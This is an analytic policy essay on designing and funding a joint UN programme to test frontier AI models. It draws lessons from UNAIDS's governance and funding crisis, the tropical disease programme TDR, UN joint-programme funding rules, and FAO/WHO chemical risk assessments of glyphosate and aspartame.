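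In *Joint Inspection Unit Review of the Management and Administration of UNAIDS*, Carlsson (2019) gave the management's response to the inspectors, Cronin and Kamioka. She welcomed their recognition of civil society's role as best practice and of the programme as a model for UN reform, but objected to the way the review treated AIDS as less of an emergency than before. Her objection also matters for the assessment of the board, because the inspectors accepted that "light governance" may have suited the rush to get UNAIDS working in 1996. They criticised the board for not changing its habits in the two decades that followed.

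Defenders also cite the fall in deaths. Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, told the board in December 2025 that annual AIDS deaths had fallen by 70 per cent since their peak in 2004, and that new infections had fallen by 40 per cent between 2010 and 2024 (Mohammed, in *Deputy Secretary-General, Addressing UNAIDS Programme Coordination Board, Highlights Transition Strategy*). UNAIDS deserves some of the credit, since it set the targets, collected the data and pressed governments to act. But most of the treatment depended on much cheaper drugs, American aid, the Global Fund and the affected countries' own health services. Nobody knows how many people would have died under a different coordinating body, so the figures are weak evidence for this particular design.

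The seats are the more useful precedent for an AI programme, but it is less obvious than at UNAIDS who should fill them, because general-purpose models affect almost everyone. Candidates include independent security researchers, hospitals and other users that have suffered AI incidents, and representatives of countries that use frontier models but do not build them. AI companies would want seats too, but they would resemble the manufacturers of AIDS drugs more than the patients, and UNAIDS's example gives no reason to let them help govern the body that tests their products.

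### The attempt to close UNAIDS

In September 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed to "sunset" UNAIDS by the end of 2026 and move its expertise into other UN organisations in 2027. The proposal was part of UN80, his reform programme, which was also needed to save money during a severe funding shortage.

It conflicted with a decision the board had already made. In June 2025 the board endorsed a two-phase transformation, with a review by June 2027, and ECOSOC noted the decision in July. The first phase meant a much smaller secretariat and fewer country offices. Devex reports that the second might have ended in closure around 2030. Both sides therefore expected UNAIDS to shrink and perhaps to disappear, but they disagreed about the timetable and about whose decision it was.

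Mohammed argued that spreading the work among the co-sponsors would strengthen it, and asked the board to recognise the constraints on donors. She later said that Guterres wanted to anchor the response more firmly in individual countries. These reasons for reorganising the work do not explain the deadline, and Angeli Achrekar, a deputy executive director of UNAIDS, told IPS that she and her colleagues were not sure why Guterres had chosen 2026.

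The opposition included both donor and recipient countries. Fifty-four African governments criticised the proposal in a joint statement (Usher, *UN80*, 2025). Germany and the Netherlands, the largest funders of HIV work after the United States, asked why the UN had abandoned the existing plan (Health Policy Watch, *With Future of UNAIDS in Question, Top Official Says ‘Very Difficult’*). More than 1,000 NGOs also objected (EATG, *UNAIDS board launches new process for transition amid sunset calls*, 2025). The board's NGO members argued that the point was to keep bold leadership and strong coordination, not to protect an institution (UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation, *With the HIV response in crisis, UNAIDS must not be sunset*, 2025). However, Anders Nordström, a Swedish global health expert, agreed with closure in principle, though the speed surprised him.

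In October 2025 the board reaffirmed its own plan, and in December it asked for a working group to settle the details. The United Nations still listed closing UNAIDS as an objective of UN80, so for some months the board and the secretary-general's office had different aims. The group's 12 members and two facilitators served as individuals, and members nominated by the co-sponsors could not be involved in governing the programme. This was an improvement on 1994, when the agencies wrote the rules for themselves.

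The UNAIDS board rejected closure on 26 October 2026, and allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) describes the decision as unanimous. The board chose a central "hub" that will lead on advocacy, coordination, data and support for communities. It also approved a work plan and budget for 2027, according to Radio Generation's *UNAIDS board rules out shutdown, pledges continued HIV support*. UNAIDS will therefore continue past the end of 2026, unless ECOSOC, which created it, decides otherwise.

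The board has kept the programme open, but this is a smaller victory than it sounds. Cullinan reports that the secretariat had already cut its staff from 608 to 294, with only 19 of them left at its Geneva headquarters. The term of the executive director, Winnie Byanyima, ends in December, and the secretary-general, whose office wanted to close the programme, has to appoint an interim head to manage the transition.

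### A programme with one agency in charge

The Special Programme for Research and Training in Tropical Diseases (TDR) has a simpler chain of command. It began in 1975 and pays for research on diseases such as malaria and river blindness. UNICEF, UNDP, the World Bank and WHO sponsor it, but WHO alone executes it, so it employs the staff, signs the contracts and keeps the accounts.

A Joint Coordinating Board approves TDR's plans and budget. Its members are the sponsoring organisations, donor governments, and governments of countries where the diseases are common. Scientists serving as individuals advise on the research. WHO's director-general appoints the programme's director after consulting the other sponsors.

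If this board decides to fund a drug trial, WHO's staff can commission it from a hospital or university. UNICEF does not have to create a post, and the World Bank does not have to find a willing borrower. TDR has also worked with private firms in this way. In the 1980s it supported trials of ivermectin as a treatment for river blindness. The American company Merck had first sold the drug for animals, and has donated it for treating river blindness since 1987.

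TDR's director still answers to both the coordinating board, for the programme, and WHO's director-general, as an employee. But only one agency, WHO, stands between the board's decisions and the people who carry them out. TDR depends on that agency, so it is affected when WHO freezes hiring or loses a large member state. The other sponsors may also gradually come to see the programme as WHO's responsibility.

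TDR also has an easier job. Commissioning research takes a small team and a budget, whereas UNAIDS was supposed to change what 11 organisations do in dozens of countries. So TDR's smoother operation does not prove that UNAIDS would have worked better under WHO, especially since WHO had already tried to lead the AIDS response and lost the other agencies' cooperation.

### Choices for an AI programme

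Testing frontier models is more like TDR's work than UNAIDS's. It needs a few specialists, secure computers and contracts with outside laboratories, but hardly any country offices. One executing agency could hire the testers and answer for their work, with the other parents lending experts under its direction. A file that describes how to defeat a model's safeguards would also be safer in one organisation than in several. Cronin and Kamioka had to remind UNAIDS's director to make sure that confidential information was properly secured. The UNAIDS model of many agencies with local offices would be more useful for helping governments use AI safely.

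Founders would also have to decide who appoints the head of the programme and who can dismiss them. UNAIDS divides this responsibility badly, because its board supervises a director whom someone else selects. TDR's arrangement is clearer but gives the executing agency a great deal of influence. Letting a board of governments do both would be clearer still, but it could expose the head to retaliation after an unwelcome finding about a powerful member's leading company. A fixed term would help, as would a rule that the board may dismiss the head for misconduct or failure to do the job but not for the result of an evaluation.

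UNAIDS's experience shows why a joint programme's statistics need protection from the influence of its campaigning. In 2007 UNAIDS and WHO cut their estimate of the number of people living with HIV from 39.5 million to 33.2 million, largely because better surveys in India and elsewhere had shown that the earlier figures were too high. Critics suspected that UNAIDS had accepted high numbers too readily because it campaigned for AIDS funding. The revision does not prove them right, because better data would have lowered an honest estimate as well. But the secretariat could not easily dispel the suspicion while it was both campaigning and producing the estimates. The working group on UNAIDS's future had instructions to recommend safeguards for the technical independence of UNAIDS's data.

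An AI programme could have the same problem if one of its parent organisations promotes AI, as ITU does through its annual AI for Good summit. Its founders could separate the testers from the government delegates, much as FAO and WHO separate scientists from delegates when they assess food chemicals. The board would choose which risks to test for and how to respond to the results, but it could not change them. Governments and companies that disagreed with the results could publish their objections alongside them. The board could still cut the budget of a team whose findings it disliked.

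## Who pays?

A joint programme has three possible sources of money. Its parent organisations can pass on part of their assessed contributions, which member states owe under an agreed scale. Codex relies mainly on this money. States and other donors can make voluntary contributions, often for a stated purpose. UNAIDS relies entirely on these, according to Devex's *Board agrees for UNAIDS to use its reserves for restructuring*. Firms can pay cost-recovery fees, meant to cover the cost of evaluating their products, and some schemes that inspect medicines charge the manufacturers.

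The source of a programme's money matters most when a funder dislikes its findings. A voluntary donor can stop paying. A state owes its assessed contribution to the parent organisation whatever the programme finds, and its share depends mostly on national income, so it can't easily pay less in response. It can still pay late or leave the organisation, and the parent's governing body decides how much of the money to pass on to the programme.

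Donors can also restrict how a programme uses their money. UN organisations broadly distinguish "core" funding, which a programme can spend on anything in its approved plan, from "non-core" funding for a project the donor has chosen. A programme with plenty of non-core money may still struggle to pay for administrative work such as accounting.

### Who holds the money, and who answers for it

The UN Sustainable Development Group (UNSDG), which brings together the UN organisations that work on development, sets standard rules for joint programmes. The 2022 version, the *Guidance Note on a New Generation of Joint Programmes*, allows three arrangements. Suppose that WHO, ITU and UNESCO want to test AI models together, and that Norway and Japan are willing to pay.

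Under parallel funding, each organisation raises, holds and spends its own money within a shared work plan. Norway might pay WHO to test for biological risks while Japan pays ITU to test for hacking. Each organisation is accountable for its own part of the work.

Under consolidated funding, which the UN called "pooled" until 2022, the three organisations combine their money and one of them, the managing agent, holds it. If WHO is the managing agent, it spends the money under its own financial rules and is accountable for both the finances and the results. UNDP describes this accountability as complete. TDR, the tropical disease programme, works in much the same way.

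Under pass-through funding, Norway and Japan pay into a single account, which one UN organisation holds as administrative agent. A steering committee decides how to divide the money, and the agent normally transfers each share within three to five days. WHO, ITU and UNESCO are each fully accountable for the money they receive. The agent must handle the account properly and report on it, but it isn't responsible for the quality of WHO's tests. One of the three also coordinates the work as convening agent, a role that carries no financial responsibility.

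| Arrangement | Who holds the money | Who answers for it | Charges | Suggested minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Each organisation | Each organisation, for its own part | Each organisation's own overhead rate | None |
| Consolidated (formerly "pooled") | Managing agent | Managing agent, for money and results | Managing agent's own overhead rate | $200,000 per organisation |
| Pass-through | Administrative agent, then each recipient | Each recipient for its share; the agent for the account | 1% agent fee and 7% overhead | $1 million per organisation |

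Consolidated funding would suit an AI programme with one executing agency, because a donor or a company with a complaint would deal with a single organisation. Pass-through funding lets donors support several organisations through one account, but it divides responsibility among the recipients, which has caused UNAIDS a lot of trouble.

The rules cover accountability for funds but not who would compensate a company if a tester in an AI programme leaked details of its unreleased model. They were also written mainly for development work in particular countries, and in 2022 UNSDG was still preparing guidance for global programmes. Partners from outside the UN system may join, but they must bring their own resources and cannot receive any from the UN participants, so a programme with the OECD as a parent would probably need its own financial agreement.

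The charges for pass-through funding have been stable. The administrative agent keeps 1 per cent of what donors contribute, which UNDP says is meant to cover the full cost of the agent's work. Each recipient charges 7 per cent for indirect costs that it cannot assign to one project, such as personnel departments and buildings. The UN MPTF Office's *FAQs for Multi Partner Trust Funds* (2024) gives the same two rates. Recipients are not allowed to pass the money to one another, because each could then charge overhead on the same dollars.

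### Codex has a small, fairly steady budget

Codex's core budget has recently been roughly $9 million every two years. FAO provides about four-fifths of it and WHO the rest, mostly from their members' assessed contributions. The budget pays for a small secretariat and the Commission's meetings.

Most of the money therefore depends on FAO's own budget. In 2005 the Codex Alimentarius Commission discussed a budget for 2006–07 based on FAO's "zero real growth" scenario, in which spending would rise only with prices. The secretariat expected to continue roughly the same activities if it made some further savings. The Commission could comment on the figures, but FAO's Conference would decide whether to approve the scenario.

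FAO calculates that it lost about 7 per cent of its purchasing power between 2012 and 2023. Its budget for 2026–27 does not rise with inflation, so it is abolishing 177 vacant posts. Even so, its members named Codex among the work it should protect. Food Safety Magazine's *FAO Proposes Budget Increase for Codex Commission as 48th Session Begins* (2025) reports a proposed increase of $500,000 for Codex over the same two years, which is small for FAO but would be noticeable in Codex's $9 million budget. Codex has also been fortunate that the United States left WHO, which provides the smaller share of that budget, rather than FAO.

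Governments also contribute by hosting the committees that draft standards. FAO and WHO's *CODEX* (2023) names ten countries that did so in the previous year, including China and the United States. An AI programme could accept similar help, such as laboratory space or time on a public supercomputer. A host gains some influence because a Codex host normally also supplies the committee's chair, but the full Commission still has to adopt the standard.

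The scientific advice behind the standards has separate budgets at FAO and WHO. These depend more on voluntary contributions, so funding for the advice is less secure than funding for the meetings that use it. If money for a scientific assessment runs out, delegates can still meet, but they may have no scientific basis for a safety limit.

An AI programme that divided its funding the same way would be in a worse position than Codex, because Codex's scientists mainly assess studies that others have paid for, whereas AI evaluators have to run many of the tests themselves. If assessed contributions covered only the board and secretariat, the testing, which costs more, would depend on voluntary donors.

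### UNAIDS lost its largest donor's support

The UNAIDS board approved a core budget of $187 million a year for 2024 and 2025, which could rise to $210 million if donors gave enough (UNAIDS). The programme depended heavily on the United States, which gave $111 million in 2024, or 49 per cent of the programme's funding, according to DevelopmentAid's *UNAIDS’ future in doubt as UN and agency diverge on closure plans*. After the United States froze and then cut foreign aid in 2025, UNAIDS reduced that year's core budget to $150 million.

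UNAIDS's *Report of the 21st Meeting* (2026), from its external oversight committee, shows a further fall in funding. In May 2026 the secretariat expected $58.5 million in core contributions for the year, less than a third of what the board had approved for each of the previous two years, and $67.5 million in non-core funding. Neither figure included an American contribution still under negotiation, so the total may be higher.

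The fall in core income affected the co-sponsoring agencies as well as the secretariat. By March 2025 the secretariat had transferred $17.8 million to them for that year, according to EATG, a European network of HIV activists. The secretariat also warned that it would give them nothing if core funding fell below $60 million, and the projection for 2026 was just under that amount. "We cannot take on more work with less money," an official at one of the agencies said. The board's October 2026 plan still relies on these agencies to do more.

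By April 2026 the staff cuts had left the secretariat with less than a third of the 904 people it employed in 2011. It had 75 country offices at the end of 2024, but by the spring of 2026 it had only 15, along with 11 offices that each covered several countries. The oversight committee warned that the work had not shrunk nearly as much as the staff, and that more people could burn out and leave as a result.

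UNAIDS also had fewer people to check its work. Management had wanted to expand the ethics office but left it with one person. The internal audits planned for 2026 fell behind schedule, mostly because management asked to postpone them. An AI safety programme that handled companies' secrets would take a serious risk if it saved money by reducing such checks.

Shrinking UNAIDS is also expensive. Devex puts the cost of restructuring at $32.8 million over 2025 and 2026. The board let the executive director draw up to $15 million from a $35 million reserve. Without a reserve, UNAIDS would have had to cut its remaining activities to pay for the redundancies.

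UNAIDS had set aside $180.3 million in a fund for the health insurance of retired staff, but it needs only $56.7 million of that because it now employs fewer people. In 2025 WHO, whose rules govern the fund, barred participants from getting surplus money back unless they withdraw or the fund closes. The surplus is about twice the core income that UNAIDS expected for 2026, and the secretariat is discussing it with WHO. An AI programme would avoid this problem if its hosting agreement settled who owns any surplus.

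### What $100 million would buy

No AI testing programme of this kind exists, so the following budget is hypothetical. Suppose donors put $100 million a year into a pass-through fund. The administrative agent takes 1 per cent, leaving $99 million for the participating organisations. They charge overhead at 7 per cent of their direct costs, so about $92.5 million ($99 million divided by 1.07) goes to the work and about $6.5 million to overhead.

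Now suppose the fund loses a donor that provided 40 per cent of its money, a smaller share than the United States provided at UNAIDS. The fund then receives $60 million, of which about $55.5 million is available for the work. The table also shows the result if the founders had capped each donor's share at 22 per cent, the ceiling for a single state's share of the UN's regular budget.

| Case | Contributions | After the agent's fee | Overhead | Left for the work |
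|---|---|---|---|---|
| All donors pay | $100m | $99.0m | $6.5m | $92.5m |
| A donor of 40% leaves | $60m | $59.4m | $3.9m | $55.5m |
| A donor of 22% leaves | $78m | $77.2m | $5.1m | $72.2m |

These charges look small compared with the loss of a donor, which would do more damage than the table shows. Suppose $30 million of the annual spending goes on secure computing and permanent staff that the programme can't cut quickly. That leaves $62.5 million for everything else when all donors pay, but only $25.5 million if the donor providing 40 per cent of the budget leaves. Spending on new tests and outside experts would then fall by almost three-fifths, before any redundancy costs.

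With all its donors, the imagined programme would have about as much for its work as Britain's AI Security Institute has in total. If it lost its largest donor, it would have a little over three-fifths as much. The institute put its funding at £66 million a year in 2025, or about $90 million, so the £360 million of government backing that The New York Times reports presumably covers several years. Comparing the two budgets overstates the programme's relative resources, because the institute's figure excludes its access to public supercomputers.

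A programme with $55 million could still do useful work, especially if national institutes lent it staff and equipment. It would have trouble matching Britain's institute across several kinds of risk, and would also have to pay for translation, international meetings and reports to many governments.

### States

States are the most obvious funders, because they need to know whether an AI system threatens their citizens and can pay for tests that have no commercial value. But the governments with the most money to spend on AI tend to want their own companies to succeed, so a large donor might press a programme to test foreign models first or to publish a result about a domestic company quietly.

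*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), published by AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the UN's AI panel and Dialogue depend on money from member states, above all the United States. It notes that even a panel of unpaid scientists needs money to produce its reports. The need is greater for a testing programme, which requires paid staff and computers. But the article goes too far in treating all UN activity as dependent on states. UNAIDS, for example, has a multi-year grant from the Mastercard Foundation, and a small but growing number of the countries where it works now also contribute.

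For an AI programme, many medium-sized contributions would be safer than one large one. A cap on each donor's share would help, as would multi-year pledges and a reserve large enough to scale the programme down in an orderly way. But founders who enforced the cap would have to turn away money or wait until other donors came forward.

Guterres has proposed a different way to attract state money, a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The Berliner Zeitung reports that the fund sought about $3 billion in initial pledges and had no named donors in November 2026. A third of that amount would pay for the imagined programme, at $100 million a year, for ten years.

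The fund is meant to help countries build AI capacity, so it may not be able to pay for tests of frontier models, though some tests could serve both purposes. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A university in Pretoria or Bridgetown could use capacity-building money to test whether a model's safeguards also fail more often in those languages, which wealthier institutes have less reason to fund. However, the $3 billion is only a target, and a programme could not use it to hire anyone until donors contribute.

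### Philanthropy

Foundations can often decide faster than governments and can fund research that no ministry wants to pay for. They already support much of the independent work on AI evaluation. A foundation also has no national AI industry to protect, which could reassure governments that do not trust tests funded by the US or Chinese government.

Foundation grants can create conflicts of interest. Some of the largest donors to AI safety made their fortunes in technology, and some hold or have held shares in AI companies. A programme would have to ask about such investments before accepting a grant, and publish the answers.

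Even a donor with no investments to declare can influence a programme by choosing what to fund. The Gates Foundation is one of WHO's largest contributors and gives mostly for specific purposes. Critics have long complained that this shifts WHO's priorities, even when nobody disputes a particular project's value. In AI, a foundation might pay generously for research on engineered viruses and nothing for the less fashionable work of repeating old tests on new models. Foundation money would therefore be better suited to developing new tests than to paying the staff who must report on every model.

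### The firms

Frontier AI companies could easily afford to pay for evaluations of their models, and it is arguably fair that they should. At Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country. She was talking about liability after an accident, but the same principle supports making companies pay for tests that might prevent one.

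If a company pays for its own evaluation and can choose the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. Critics of credit-rating agencies made this complaint after the financial crisis, because banks had paid the agencies to rate the banks' own securities. A joint programme that was the only recognised evaluator would not have to compete for customers, although it might still worry about losing their fees.

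The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and in return it accepted deadlines for its decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The agency disputed the finding. The finding suggests that an AI programme should be careful about promising companies a fast result in return for a fee. It is not evidence that the fees themselves made reviewers lenient, because a deadline could cause mistakes whoever was paying.

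Fees would also leave gaps, because a company that did not want its model tested would not apply, and nobody would then pay for an evaluation that might be especially important. Only a few firms build frontier models, so each would provide a large part of the income. If five firms paid equal shares and one left, the programme would lose a fifth of its fees.

A shared fund would make evaluators less dependent on any single company whose models they assess. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent AI safety research. With such a fund, no company pays directly for the evaluation of its own model, but the companies can still decide together whether to renew the funding.

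A compulsory levy would provide more secure funding. Every firm above a certain size would pay each year, regardless of whether it had a model under test or what the last test had found. The programme could then also examine models whose developers had not applied, if it could get access to them. Neither a joint programme nor its parent organisations could impose such a levy on private firms, so the firms' home governments would have to collect it and pass it on. For most frontier developers, that means the United States or China.

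## How do FAO and WHO jointly judge chemicals made by private firms?

Independent experts in two joint FAO/WHO committees estimate how much of a chemical people can safely consume, and government delegates in the Codex Commission use those estimates to adopt limits for food. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) has met since 1956 and covers additives such as sweeteners, as well as contaminants and traces of veterinary drugs. The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) has covered pesticides since 1963, according to FAO's *Scientific advice*.

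*International Standards for Regulatory Deference Relating to National Food Control Systems* (Wearne, Hinder and Heilandt, 2024) describes the experts as risk assessors and the Commission as the risk manager. An assessor estimates how likely a chemical is to harm people at a given intake. A manager decides how to respond, and can also consider trade, farming practice and what laboratories can measure. All three writers have held senior posts in Codex, so they know the system well and have reason to like it. They count well over ten thousand Codex texts, most of them numerical limits.

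FAO and WHO also share the choice of experts. For JECFA, FAO picks the specialists who define an additive's identity and purity, while WHO picks the toxicologists, according to FAO's *Calls for data and experts*. Both invite experts on how much of each food people eat.

### Glyphosate, from nomination to limit

Glyphosate is the weedkiller that the American company Monsanto began selling as Roundup in 1974. The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) has assessed it several times, most controversially in 2016.

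A pesticide first needs a place on JMPR's schedule. The Codex Committee on Pesticide Residues, made up of government delegates, ranks the nominations, and the Commission approves the list. A company normally sponsors a new pesticide and commits to supplying the data. The 2026 schedule included one new compound from BASF, another sponsored jointly by BASF and Sumitomo, and a request to cover glyphosate on tree nuts, according to National Law Review's *CODEX ALIMENTARIUS* (2025).

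By contrast, the 2016 review began after the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in March 2015. According to WHO's *Food safety* (2016), WHO had planned a new assessment by mid-2015. A call for data followed in October.

Such calls are for full laboratory reports, including results for individual animals. Manufacturers reply with a dossier of studies they have carried out or paid for. For a pesticide, the dossier includes feeding studies in rats and other animals, and field trials that measure how much of the chemical remains on a crop at harvest. For an additive, the committee also wants to know which foods it will go into and how laboratories can detect it, according to WHO's *Food Additives*.

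JMPR's experts met from 9 to 13 May 2016. Between 15 and 35 attend a typical meeting, and they serve as individuals. For each chemical they look for the highest dose at which the test animals showed no harmful effect. For glyphosate this was 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, from a long-term study in which rats on higher doses developed changes in their salivary glands. The experts then divide the dose by a safety factor, usually 100. This allows a factor of ten because people may be more sensitive than rats, and another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. The result is the acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk:

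ADI = no-effect dose ÷ safety factor = 100 mg/kg ÷ 100 = 1 mg per kilogram of body weight per day

Someone who weighs 60 kilograms could therefore take in 60 milligrams a day. JMPR set this figure in 2004 and reaffirmed it in 2016. Choosing which study to base the figure on takes judgement. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) started from a study of pregnant rabbits with a no-effect dose of 50 milligrams, and arrived at half JMPR's figure.

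The experts propose a residue limit high enough to cover the residue found in field trials, where farmers use the product as regulators have approved. According to *The Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) and the review of glyphosate* (Bauer-Panskus, 2016), JMPR proposed a limit of 20 milligrams per kilogram for glyphosate in soya beans in 1994, shortly before Monsanto launched soya that could survive the weedkiller.

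The experts then check that the proposed limits are safe. They multiply the typical residue in each food by the amount people eat, add up the results, divide by body weight and compare the total with the acceptable daily intake (ADI). To reach the ADI from soya alone, a 60-kilogram person would have to eat three kilograms of beans a day, all containing the maximum permitted residue. A crop that exceeds its limit therefore indicates bad farming practice but isn't necessarily dangerous.

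Governments make the final decision. The Codex Committee on Pesticide Residues' *Request for comments on the MRL recommendations arising from JMPR (2025)* (2026) invited members and observers, including trade associations, to comment on the limits from JMPR's 2025 meeting. The committee then discusses the proposals and forwards those it accepts to the Commission. The full procedure has eight steps and two rounds of comments. In November 2024, however, the Commission adopted pesticide limits at "Step 5/8", a shortcut that omits the second round, according to the US agriculture department's briefing *Draft U.S. Positions for the 56th Session of the Codex Committee* (2025).

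At its September 2025 session, the committee forwarded about 200 limits. The European Union and Switzerland recorded reservations about several, in some cases because EFSA had not finished its own assessment. Delegates can reject or delay a limit, but they do not recalculate the ADI.

### What the experts can and cannot see

JECFA and JMPR don't run their own tests. JMPR's experts work from the original studies, the sponsor's dossier, published research and data from Codex members, according to FAO and WHO's *Pesticide residues in food* (2025). They can ask for a missing study and decline to set an acceptable daily intake (ADI) without it. But they can't repeat an experiment, and they may never learn of one that a company left out.

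This makes them dependent on honest laboratories. In 1976 American inspectors began to uncover fabricated results at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested chemicals for many manufacturers. Governments responded with good laboratory practice rules, which require laboratories to keep their raw data and admit inspectors. The rules make fraud harder, but a company still decides which studies to commission and which laboratory to hire. Since 2021 the European Union has also required companies to notify EFSA of the studies they commission to support an application, so that they can't easily leave out a study with unfavourable results. An AI programme could copy this rule and ask developers to register their safety tests before running them.

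FAO and WHO promise to safeguard confidential studies submitted to JECFA and to use them only for the evaluation. They publish summaries of the studies in monographs. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a company can have its data returned afterwards at its own expense, or the secretariats will destroy it, though they may keep key material for up to five years. Companies are more willing to submit trade secrets on these terms, but an outside scientist who doubts a conclusion can't examine the studies behind it. After five years, the committee might have to ask the company for the studies again.

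This choice would be harder for an AI programme, because later evaluators would need detailed records to check an old result, and those records would be dangerous if they leaked.

### How long it takes

The 2016 glyphosate review was fast. The experts met seven months after the call for data and 14 months after IARC's classification, and WHO says this was the earliest possible date. JECFA's planned review of PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, is slower. The call for data went out in June 2026 with a deadline of 1 December, and the experts will meet in November 2027, 17 months after the call, according to WHO's *Food Contaminants* (2026). An AI company might replace its leading model several times in that period.

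Codex needs more time to turn JMPR's advice into limits. JMPR reviewed 38 pesticides in 2025, according to WHO's *Pesticide residues in food*. Governments received the request for comments in June 2026, and the Codex committee had provisionally scheduled its next session for the second half of that year.

The committees also lack money and staff. JECFA deferred dioxins, planned to assess only arsenic at its October 2025 meeting, and postponed a meeting on veterinary drugs, according to Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025). Delegates at the pesticide committee's 2025 session could find no source of funds or staff for even short-term improvements at JMPR. They asked the Commission to remind FAO and WHO how much Codex depends on JMPR.

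Some of the delay comes from having two parent organisations. In 2023 JMPR agreed to adopt a new way of estimating intake, which takes more account of individual diets. In 2024 its residue specialists dissented, partly because they thought one version of the method would overestimate long-term exposure. USDA describes this as a disagreement between FAO and WHO, and neither organisation can overrule the other. Governments raised further concerns in September 2025 and asked to see the models and data. For now, JMPR uses the old method and reports results from the new one alongside it. This is a reasonable way to handle a scientific dispute, and JMPR published the dissent. But if the parent organisations of an AI programme disagreed about how to measure a model's hacking ability, the developer would probably not wait a year for them to settle it.

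### The complaint about the glyphosate experts

On 16 May 2016 JMPR announced that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. Campaigners immediately questioned the independence of two of its experts, Alan Boobis, who co-chaired the meeting, and Angelo Moretto, its rapporteur. Both had roles in the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a scientific organisation that receives money from industry. Greenpeace's *Industry ties raise questions about UN body assessing glyphosate cancer risk* cites what appears to be ILSI's list of major donors for 2012, which shows more than $500,000 from Monsanto and a similar sum from CropLife International, the pesticide makers' association.

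WHO replied that it had checked every expert's declaration of interests and found no conflict. It excludes experts who have done paid work for industry, or personally received industry research grants, relating to a chemical on the agenda. WHO said that the experts' ILSI roles were unpaid and that none of the experts led or co-led the institute. The campaign group Testbiotech disputed this last point in an open letter to WHO's director-general, *Experts with strong affiliations to industry must be removed from the FAO/WHO* (2016). According to the letter, Boobis chaired the board of trustees of ILSI's global umbrella organisation and was a vice-president of ILSI Europe.

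The two sides were partly applying different tests. WHO asked whether anyone had paid an expert for work on glyphosate, while the campaigners objected to long-standing ties with the industry as a whole. According to Greenpeace, EFSA had already taken the stricter view and no longer let its panel members also work with ILSI. Outsiders couldn't judge the declarations because WHO keeps them confidential.

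Some of the campaigners' evidence was weaker. Testbiotech first described Boobis as a member of a group that British American Tobacco had set up, and corrected this after he explained that he had attended one meeting, unpaid. But its worry about JMPR had a precedent. In the 1990s the tobacco industry secretly paid a toxicologist, Gaston Vettorazzi, to steer JMPR away from declaring a fungicide carcinogenic, as Bauer-Panskus recounts from the industry's documents.

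None of this proves that industry ties changed the result on glyphosate. Regulators elsewhere reached similar conclusions, as the German risk assessment institute, BfR, pointed out. Those conclusions were not fully independent, because the regulators reviewed many of the same company studies and BfR's own scientists had worked on earlier JMPR assessments. Still, the agreement among regulators makes it unlikely that two people at one meeting decided the outcome.

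WHO's rule would be too narrow for AI. Barring a scientist who owns shares in one AI company from judging that company's models would not be enough, because the scientist also has a financial interest in its competitors' results. The programme could exclude anyone with a stake in any frontier developer and publish the declarations of interest. This would leave fewer candidates, since many of the people who understand these models best have worked for the companies that build them.

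### Two answers on aspartame

On 14 July 2023, IARC and JECFA jointly announced their findings on the sweetener aspartame in *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023). IARC classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", and JECFA kept its acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. That limit allows a 70-kilogram adult 2,800 milligrams a day, the amount in roughly 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink.

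IARC identifies hazards, meaning things that could cause cancer under some circumstances. Its categories reflect the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. JECFA assesses risk, which is the chance of harm at the amounts people consume.

The two bodies read the human evidence on aspartame in much the same way. IARC found "limited" evidence of a link with liver cancer, mainly from studies of people who drank artificially sweetened drinks. These people are more likely to have diabetes or be overweight, and both conditions raise the risk of liver cancer on their own. JECFA found the evidence of a link "not convincing". IARC has a category for such evidence, but JECFA needed a good reason to change its ADI and did not find one.

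The same explanation, that IARC and JMPR were asking different questions, works less well for glyphosate because they also disagreed about the science. WHO nevertheless relied on it heavily in 2016. IARC considered only published studies, while JMPR also used unpublished ones. IARC found strong evidence that glyphosate could damage genes. JMPR gave more weight to studies of mammals that had swallowed the chemical, and concluded that such damage was unlikely at the doses people get from food.

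In both cases WHO appeared to contradict itself, because IARC is part of WHO and WHO also co-sponsors JECFA and JMPR. Brazil and the United States were among the governments that later asked IARC and WHO to coordinate better, according to IP-Watch (2017). Scientific American's *WHO Cancer Agency Asked Experts to Withhold Weed-Killer Documents* reports that the conflict over glyphosate delayed the European Union's decision on whether to relicense it and led senior American lawmakers to question IARC's public funding. Publishing the aspartame findings together was an improvement, because readers got both answers and the reason for the difference on the same day.

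AI evaluators could easily produce the same confusion. One institute might remove a model's safeguards and find that it can plan a cyberattack, while another tests the public version and finds that it refuses, and both results would be correct. A joint programme and the national institutes working alongside it would need to agree in advance to state which version they had tested and whether they were reporting a hazard or a risk.

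### Why a voluntary limit matters

Codex standards are voluntary, but international trade law has given them much more influence. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, has required members to base their measures on international standards where these exist. It names Codex as the source of standards for food safety. If a country's limit conforms to Codex, the WTO presumes it is lawful. A country that wants a stricter limit needs a scientific justification. Wearne and colleagues report a broad consensus that the SPS Agreement made Codex standards legally binding in practice.

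The EC–Hormones dispute suggests that "binding" is too strong. From 1989 the European Community banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, although JECFA had found the residues safe if farmers used the hormones properly. In July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, the Codex Commission adopted standards for five of the six hormones in dispute by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The delegates' votes could now affect a trade case, which helps explain why they were so divided despite JECFA's finding.

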